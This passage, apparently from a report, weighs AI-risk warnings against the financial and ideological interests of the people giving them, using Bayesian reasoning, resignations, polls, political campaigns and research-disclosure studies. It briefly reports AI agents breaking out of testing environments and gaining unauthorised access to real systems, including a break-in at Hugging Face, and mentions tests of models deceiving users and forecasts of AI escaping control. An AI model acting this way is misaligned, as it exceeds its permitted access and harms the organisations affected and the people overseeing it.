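The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A financial interest raises *b*, because the expert would often warn even if the claim were false, and this makes the warning less informative. But your belief still rises, from 10% to 15%. It would be a mistake to become *more* confident that AI was safe because an AI executive predicted catastrophe.

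A critic could reject this conclusion only by arguing that the executive is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. This could happen if, for example, a company would boast about an imaginary danger but keep quiet about a real one for fear of lawsuits. But staff who were only boasting would be calmer in private than in public, and Jacob Coxon reported the opposite.

The same discount applies to claims that AI is safe. If an investor in AI would call it safe with probability 0.95 when it is safe and 0.6 when it isn't, hearing the investor say so should lower your belief that it is dangerous from 10% to 6.6%. If a disinterested expert would call it safe with probability 0.9 when it is safe and 0.1 when it isn't, hearing the same claim from the expert should lower your belief from 10% to 1.2%.

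For tobacco, we can estimate how often reviewers with industry ties call a harmful product harmless. Passive smoking is harmful, yet 94% of the reviews by authors with such ties concluded that it wasn't. Even if those authors would always recognise a harmless product, one such review could raise a reader's belief that passive smoking is harmless from 10% to only 10.6%. Only 10 of the 75 reviews by authors without ties reached the wrong conclusion, so the same verdict from one of them could raise that belief to about 45%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI.

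### What Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after ten years there. Swoboda and colleagues report that he mainly wanted to be free to criticise the company, but Hinton said at the time that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He gave up a senior job, but he also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, presumes that the researchers who left Google over safety had already received their shares. So leaving probably cost Hinton less money than it would have cost a younger colleague. He still made a non-financial sacrifice, since he was telling the world that his life's work might be a disaster.

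Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him his shares. Alexander puts their value at $2 million, while Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he probably lost nothing. But he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence of what he believed at the time.

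Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though Mills does not give a value. Coxon still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If the advertising theory is right that frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable, he could still profit a little from his warning, but he will probably lose money if the talk leads to a slowdown.

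These decisions make it hard to believe that any of the three was warning people for the money. But someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Suppose that every expert would be convinced of the danger if it were real, that a fifth would be honestly convinced even if it weren't, and that half of those convinced would resign. Then *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, and a resignation raises your belief from 10% to 36%. Reaching the table's 74% requires both honest mistakes and dishonest warnings to be rare.

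Coxon was also making two claims, and the evidence is stronger for the first, that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. His testimony on this is strong because he had worked with these people for three years, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him. He had less to add on the second claim, that they are right to be afraid. He told TIME, in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave, and that he had concluded AI was speeding up and was not under control. Outsiders had already read about most of the events he pointed to.

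### What people gain by leaving

Sceptics reply that a dramatic resignation also has rewards. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after his announcement, and remarks that he must have more choices than he did a week earlier. He has talked about writing independent commentary or working for an auditing agency, and he told TIME he would like to do work similar to that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. TIME reports that Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, now helps lead alignment work at Anthropic.

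The most lucrative departure was the one that led to Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman note in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the company began when OpenAI employees left over safety concerns. At the offer price in November 2026, its founders' shares were worth about $140 billion.

These rewards weaken the evidence only to the extent that people could foresee them. Anthropic's founders could not have known in 2021 what their company would be worth. Fame is also hard to foresee. Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon, none of which drew as much attention. Coxon could more easily have foreseen a job in AI safety, because donors are spending heavily on the field and its employers want people from the labs. Seeking such a job would still be an odd way to get rich, since he already worked at a frontier lab and was two months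 away from owning part of it.

A better objection to Coxon as a witness concerns his convictions. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was an effective altruist before he worked on a frontier model. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship at a London "college of political technology" and a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he has a stake in this too. If he is right about Coxon's history, Coxon was more likely than most engineers to become alarmed whatever he saw at the labs. In the formula, this raises *b* just as money would. It doesn't make Coxon insincere, and Goertzel says the fear seems heartfelt.

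Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) makes a different allegation. Its sources say that a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organisation. Help with publicity isn't evidence that anyone paid for his opinions. A false denial would matter more, because it would give readers a reason to doubt his other statements. But the allegation rests on unnamed sources.

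Resignations also pose a statistical problem, even when the witness is perfectly honest. The 74% in the table is for one expert chosen in advance, whereas the public hears only about the people who quit. If a lab has 100 researchers, and each has a 2% chance of resigning with a warning even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If all you know is that somebody at the lab resigned with a warning, your belief should rise from 10% to only about 11%. You would also need to know how many left, and how many considered leaving but stayed.

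Critics can't draw much support from the people who stayed, though. As the last column of the table shows, you can infer little from silence when people have a lot to lose by speaking. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues broadly agreed with him about the risks but felt that the race would go on without them, so the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

### How many witnesses are there?

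Counting Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon as separate witnesses, each with the probabilities in the table's last row, would raise your belief from 10% to 99.9%, which is absurd for a question on which so many experts disagree. The calculation goes wrong partly because it ignores everyone who didn't resign, and partly because it assumes that the three reached their opinions independently.

Goldman gave the extreme case of a follower who believes whatever a guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, the opinions of such followers add nothing, however many there are. One disinterested expert from the table would raise your belief from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 90%. If the second merely repeats the first, your belief stays at 50%.

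Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a risk, all are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are worth 4.8 independent ones. Adding another 900 brings the total only to 5.0.

Shared funding can make researchers' errors correlated even if nobody changes their mind for a grant. A donor who picks researchers with similar views is also likely to pick people who make similar mistakes. Surveying more of these researchers gives a more precise estimate of what people in that circle think, but does little to show whether they are wrong. The view of a sceptic funded by somebody else, or of a worried academic who has never had a grant from the usual donors, may therefore be better evidence than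 the views of dozens of additional grantees.

Hinton's testimony adds more to Kokotajlo's than Coxon's does, because Hinton spent most of his career in universities and at Google, while Coxon says that Kokotajlo's project inspires him. Testimony from colleagues is even harder to treat as independent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, who went public on the same night. They had probably heard many of the same arguments at work. They can confirm one another's accounts of what people at Anthropic believe, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true than agreement among three independent judges would be.

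Hubinger, another of the three, still worked at Anthropic, so he had a financial interest that Coxon had given up. But he wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company preparing to sell shares would be very unlikely to pay someone to say that, so his financial interest is a weaker reason to doubt this statement than to doubt his general warning that AI is powerful and dangerous.

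### Results that anyone can check

Readers need much less trust when they can check a result for themselves. TIME mentions OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 of its agents, working for 88 hours, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI profits from appearing capable, but a mathematician can check the proof without knowing anything about the company's finances.

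If a lab reports that its model deceives users, and publishes the prompts and the scoring method, outsiders with access to the same model can rerun the test. Readers can then rely on results from several groups, preferably with different funders, so the lab's financial interest matters less. It still matters somewhat because the lab chose which tests to publish.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Even a sceptic who suspects the companies of advertising can accept OpenAI's case without trusting OpenAI, because its models broke into another company, Hugging Face, which was also a witness. Coxon thinks the break-in made the escape of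 an AI system from human control seem plausible, perhaps within a couple of years. That forecast requires a good deal of judgment beyond the evidence of the break-in, so readers who rely on his judgment have reason to ask about his shares, his friends and what he believed before he joined the labs.

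## What have the accusations done to public trust and to policy?

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) measured how people's attitudes to scientific claims change when they read criticism of the research or the researcher, including allegations of financial interest. In the study, 439 American college students rated how far they favoured or opposed a list of scientific claims on a six-point scale. Each claim was credited to a named researcher, and half of the test claims came with an extra sentence attacking the research or the researcher. In one example, a Dr. Martinez reported that an ingredient of Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, students might read that Martinez had used no control group, had fabricated data, or had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight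 years.

Barnes and colleagues compared each rating with the average rating of the same claim presented on its own. Then they repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. A minus sign in the table means people found the claim less convincing.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
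| Fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| A financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| A degree from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| A reputation for sloppy work | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The conflict of interest did about as much damage as a serious flaw or outright fraud. The differences among the first four rows could easily be due to chance, so we can't conclude that the adults minded the consulting fees more than they minded the missing control group. The attacks on the researcher's competence had no reliable effect.

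Treating the first and fourth rows alike is hard to defend, because we learn almost nothing from a cancer study with no control group, while a paid consultant's study may be sound. People gave either too much weight to the money or too little to the flaw. Barnes and colleagues note that an earlier study found method mattered much more than funding to a researcher's credibility, and suggest that the results may depend on whether the people asked are scientists. They also cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedical research of being full of conflicts of interest, so the accusation can evidently be popular whether or not the science is good.

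The experiment differs from the AI dispute in several ways. Barnes and colleagues chose obscure or invented topics so that nobody would already have an opinion, whereas most people have seen a film about dangerous AI. The questionnaire stated the conflict of interest as fact, but someone who hears David Sacks accuse Anthropic may also hear Anthropic's answer and may know that Sacks is an investor. It was also obvious which result the powder's maker wanted, while people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses by predicting catastrophe.

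### Has anyone tested this on AI warnings?

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with warnings about AI. Two studies tested responses to the warnings, but neither included an attack on the people giving them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared a Harvard audience's opinions before and after a talk on the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, of several messages tested on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

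Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing how people respond to warnings from those who run AI companies. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In late July 2026, Engagious told groups of conservatives and liberals to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran the companies that made the technology, were warning about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

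The full story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came out before the second round in August. For that round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in, which gave an example of what had sounded like fearmongering in July. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

This fits the idea that people need less trust when somebody can point to an event. The evidence is weak, though, because these were focus groups with no random assignment and no published scores. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising, and adding an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Nor does the July result show why conservatives were unmoved. They may have thought the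 executives were selling something, or just disliked them.

An older survey suggests that suspicion of motives was not the usual reason for rejecting the warning. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans about the one-sentence extinction statement and had those who disagreed explain why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. The themes listed in the results include one as rare as science fiction, which 3% mentioned, but not the signatories' money or motives. However, the statement contains no names, so respondents had little reason to think about who had signed it.

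### How much did people trust AI scientists to begin with?

Americans distrusted AI scientists before the most prominent accusations began. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which respondents rated scientists on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The figures for climate scientists come from 2023 and the others from February 2025.

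| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lowest on all five of these items. They trailed scientists in general by 0.59 on trustworthiness but only 0.26 on competence. People seem to think that AI scientists are competent but doubt whether to trust them. No item measures perceived self-interest, though the ones on trust and bias come close. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Survey graphics 2024 release* (2024) includes a more direct question about how much people trust AI scientists and other scientists to act in the best interest of "people like you".

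The accusations of 2025 and 2026 can't have caused this distrust, because Sacks did not give his "Doomer Industrial Complex" speech until November 2025. The scores also barely moved between 2024 and 2025. The phrase "AI scientists" covers people who build AI as well as those who warn about it, so a low score could reflect fear of AI as easily as doubt about the warnings.

Political ideology made little difference to views of AI scientists in 2025. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, compared with 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Dror Walter, the lead researcher, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

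### Fearing AI and distrusting the people who warn about it

People can believe a warning while distrusting the person who gives it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Together, these figures imply that at least about 47% of Americans held both views.

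That combination is reasonable, because a person who thinks AI executives are reckless may find it more alarming when they admit the danger. Neither number measures whether people believe the executives' warnings, and nobody seems to have polled Americans on whether they trust the nonprofits and academics who give similar warnings.

The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. Politico's poll in September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but much of the difference must come from the wording, since a person can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely.

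The 63% also combines the 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain with the 46% who saw a large or moderate risk, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The polling company, Public First, shares its name with the campaign network that Anthropic supports but is a different organisation.

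Fear of AI doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. People who want to keep AI regulation off the agenda may therefore gain little by convincing voters that the danger is fake, since most of those who believe it's real already vote on other issues.

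### The House committee's letter about NIST

In December 2023, six members of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up a new American AI Safety Institute. NIST had told the committee's staff that it planned to fund outside research on AI safety without an open competition. Press reports named RAND as a likely recipient. The members objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of the field's research, writing that its researchers often cited one another and had not revised their work in response to outside experts.

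The letter complained about evidence and procedure, which NIST could act on. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the agency was exploring a competitive process and had not decided on any awards. The letter may well have caused that, but it is less clear that accusations about money caused the letter. Politico was reporting on RAND and Open Philanthropy at the time, which probably made the members more alert, but they might have sent the same letter to any agency that planned to award research money without a competition, whatever the subject.

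The accusations did not keep people with ties to effective altruism out of NIST's AI Safety Institute. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose nonprofit had received money from Open Philanthropy. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety the next month.

### Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan

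An accusation had a more definite effect in California a few months later. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was a sponsor of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a startup that Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly. It sold tools for testing the safety of AI models, so critics pointed out that Hendrycks could profit from a law his own organisation was promoting.

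Hendrycks's critics were right that his shares were a conflict of interest. They also meet Bero and Grundy's test that a conflict of interest is something a person can get rid of, and Hendrycks did so by giving them up. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and he challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents, continued to invest in AI.

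The accusation led to a change in who owned some shares in the startup Gray Swan, but there is little sign that it affected the law. The bill passed both houses in late August with its audit requirement intact. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The following year's SB 53 did not require audits, but companies had many reasons to oppose audits that were unrelated to the accusation. The accusation may have made some lawmakers trust the bill less, though none of the public reasons for the veto depend on it.

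### The campaign of September 2026

The attacks of September 2026 came from the government itself. On September 12, Amodei published his essay asking for a slower pace. Two days later, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

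Other officials targeted effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy. Investors and industry groups helped spread the message, as did many people with no known stake in it.

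Trump's version of the charge contradicts that of his adviser Sacks. Sacks says Anthropic wants regulation because the company would profit from it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right about the consequences, those leaders were arguing against their own financial interest, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

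The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also mentions his sister Daniela, who is married to Holden Karnofsky, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot".

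The family ties are real, and they did give Karnofsky a conflict of interest while he worked at Open Philanthropy. But the memo presents Amodei as a founding figure of a movement that, as Forlini describes it, began with two Oxford philosophers in 2009. Much of the rest is about shrimp, veganism, abortion and the rights of digital minds, and Curi and Caputo point out that the memo does not directly tie these ideas to Amodei. These topics also have no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. The Edinburgh anatomists used the same kind of boundary-work against the phrenologists, but they also had a good case against phrenology itself.

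There is little evidence that the campaign changed anything at Anthropic. The company already had a poor relationship with the administration, which had tried to label it a security risk and had temporarily banned one of its models. It had also started distancing itself from effective altruism before the memo, as Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Curi and Caputo thought the attacks might worry investors before the share offering, but the offering went ahead in November.

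### The White House Accord

On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The six include Anthropic and Nvidia, whose chief executive had agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm.

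The administration adopted part of what the campaign's targets had asked for, despite the campaign. Amodei's essay had called for common safety standards and outside evaluators. The companies had also just had a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and an election was five weeks away. Any of these seems more likely than the memo about shrimp to have led to the accord.

Trump opposed binding rules long before he began attacking effective altruism, and he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in 2025. He would probably have preferred a voluntary agreement even without the accusations. They might still have helped to keep the commitments voluntary, by making a binding law look like a concession to a fringe movement. Attacking the "doomers" may also have made it easier for him to sign a safety agreement without seeming to give in to them, although nobody involved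 has said so.

### Did the attacks spread the warning?

Forlini asks whether making effective altruism an enemy would neutralise it or give it the biggest platform it had ever had. A president who calls a claim a hoax has to repeat it, and many people who hear him will not have heard it before. Engagious found that most of its participants did not know about the Hugging Face break-in even in August.

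An attack on a warning backfires if it brings the warning to enough new people to outweigh the loss of credibility. Suppose 30% of the public has heard a warning and 40% of them believe it, which is 12% of the public. If an attack doubles the audience to 60% but only 25% of that audience believes the warning, believers rise to 15% of the public. If the audience had instead started at 60% and grown to 70%, the same loss of credibility would have reduced believers from 24% to 17.5%. These numbers are invented, but the second case was probably closer to the truth by mid-September, because Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had already reached an enormous audience.

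Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites Politico's 63%. The poll can't show this because its fieldwork ran from September 13 to 15, starting the day before Trump's posts and ending the day after. It is closer to a measure of opinion before the campaign than after it.

Later polls at least show that the campaign did not win the public over. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll, published on October 8, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The concern crossed party lines, as it had in the spring, when Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic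 about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show whether concern rose or fell in between.

Worry about AI causing human extinction has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The attacks may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried as liberals did, or liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump and his allies were so enthusiastic about AI. A comparison across three years, in which AI also became far more capable, can't separate these explanations. To separate them, a pollster would have to show some people the accusations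 and others only the warning, as Barnes and colleagues did with the foot powder.

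## Which safeguards have restored trust in other sciences?

In Barnes and colleagues' experiment, a consulting fee damaged the credibility of a scientific claim about as much as faked data did. Researchers who want to be believed therefore have good reason to address their conflicts of interest before a critic raises them, and other sciences have spent decades trying out ways to do so. A safeguard may make research more accurate without raising trust, for example if strict rules remove a bias that the public never knew about. It may also raise trust in research that is as biased as ever, as a reassuring label might. There is some good evidence that safeguards have improved research, but much less that they have raised trust.

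### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves a financial tie in place but tells readers about it so that they can make allowances. In 2009 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) introduced a standard form on which authors list their own ties. Most authors seem to be honest about them, at least in the one small field covered by *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies*, research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of 116 authors with relevant industry payments, about 77% had disclosed all their payments and 13% had disclosed none.

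Funding disclosures are only useful if readers know how to use them, and doctors respond to them inconsistently. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. The doctors could tell well-designed trials from poor ones, but they had less confidence in trials funded by a drug company, however well designed. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

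Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that this result worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. But the doctors had a reasonable case, since the usual quality checks tend to miss bias in company-sponsored trials.

Other doctors hardly reacted to the funding. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Some read that a drug company had funded the trial and that one of its authors was a consultant for the company. They rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 from those who read nothing about funding, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the psychiatrists as a group gave 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company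 can influence a study's results. The funding may have made little difference because Tijdink and colleagues had deliberately given the trial several flaws, which may already have lowered its credibility. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* also found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners.

Disclosure can change the behaviour of the person who discloses, too. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid students to advise one another about the value of coins in a jar. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in bold under the advice told the estimator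 about this conflict. The six jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation gives these results:

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
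| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers expected the estimators to discount their advice and exaggerated to make up for it, while others felt entitled to mislead people who had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough, so their errors grew. They also earned less, although the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers have reputations to protect, unlike these anonymous students, so the effect on published work may well be smaller.

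People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know that somebody chose it to mislead them. In another experiment described by Cain, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before estimating figures such as the US population. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down, but the warnings made no detectable difference.

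Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict. In a similar game in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew how many dots on a grid were filled in and gave advice on the number to someone who could see only a corner of the grid. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, as it had with the coins. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accurate guesses and a larger payment for guesses that were far too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the larger payment, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose their choice.

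The advice improved as a result, overestimating a grid of 455 filled dots by an average of 8 with disclosure and 62 without it. The share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who disclosed that they had refused the conflict were also trusted more than those who disclosed that they had accepted it (3.66 against 3.06 out of 5). This was only a game, but accuracy and trust both improved, which is rare in this research. The result suggests that Dan Hendrycks did more for his credibility by giving up his shares in Gray Swan than he could have by disclosing them.

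The largest experiment in disclosure is Open Payments, a US government website that has published drug and device companies' payments to doctors since September 2014. The companies report the payments, so the system does not depend on the doctors' honesty. Its supporters hoped it would discourage dubious payments and raise trust in medicine. It may have modestly affected the payments. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* links the disclosure law to more payments to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly for food and drink, and to a lower median payment. Research payments did not change in response.

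Trust in physicians seems to have gone down slightly after a national website began disclosing industry payments to them. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the same Americans around the time the website opened and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already published such payments, so people there served as a comparison group. Among 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor, trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison group, on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points.

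The comparison group had only 144 people from three states, so some other change in those states could explain falls this small. But there is no sign that disclosure raised trust. Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken money. The others may have been reacting to news stories about a few doctors who received huge sums, though the median was $201 a year. Kanter and colleagues worry that patients became warier even of doctors who had taken nothing. A public list of AI researchers' financial ties could have the same effect if it did not distinguish a small grant from a large shareholding.

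### Registration

Registration restricts what researchers can do with their results, so it doesn't rely on readers to adjust for possible bias. Before a trial begins, the researchers enter their plan in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, including the main outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Anyone can later check the published paper against the plan. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 ICMJE journals have required researchers to register a trial before it starts if they want to publish it there.

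Without registration, researchers can measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever turned out best. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been entered in a trial registry before publication, and 17 of them (57%) reported a benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) reported such a benefit. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on another measure of heart health. If their researchers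 had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier share.

Other changes around 2000 could have produced the same pattern, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments with less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. But the later trials did not test treatments against stronger alternatives, since 64% used a placebo for comparison, up from 60% of the earlier ones. A loss of company money doesn't seem to be the reason either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some company support.

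Many of the earlier trials' successes were on targets that may have been easier to meet, such as lower blood pressure or a wider artery, but this can't explain most of the fall in reported benefits. Kaplan and Irvin list every trial's main outcome, which allows a rough check. Among trials that judged the treatment by deaths or by events such as heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 reported a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards, a fall at least as steep as in the full set.

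Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown that registration caused the fall, though that explanation fits their data better than the alternatives they could test. If registration did cause the fall, it made the research more accurate, but they did not measure whether anyone trusted the research more. Registration also does little good when researchers never post their results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the registry had results for only 36% of completed trials that began in 2007, the year it started a results database, although the share has since grown.

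### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

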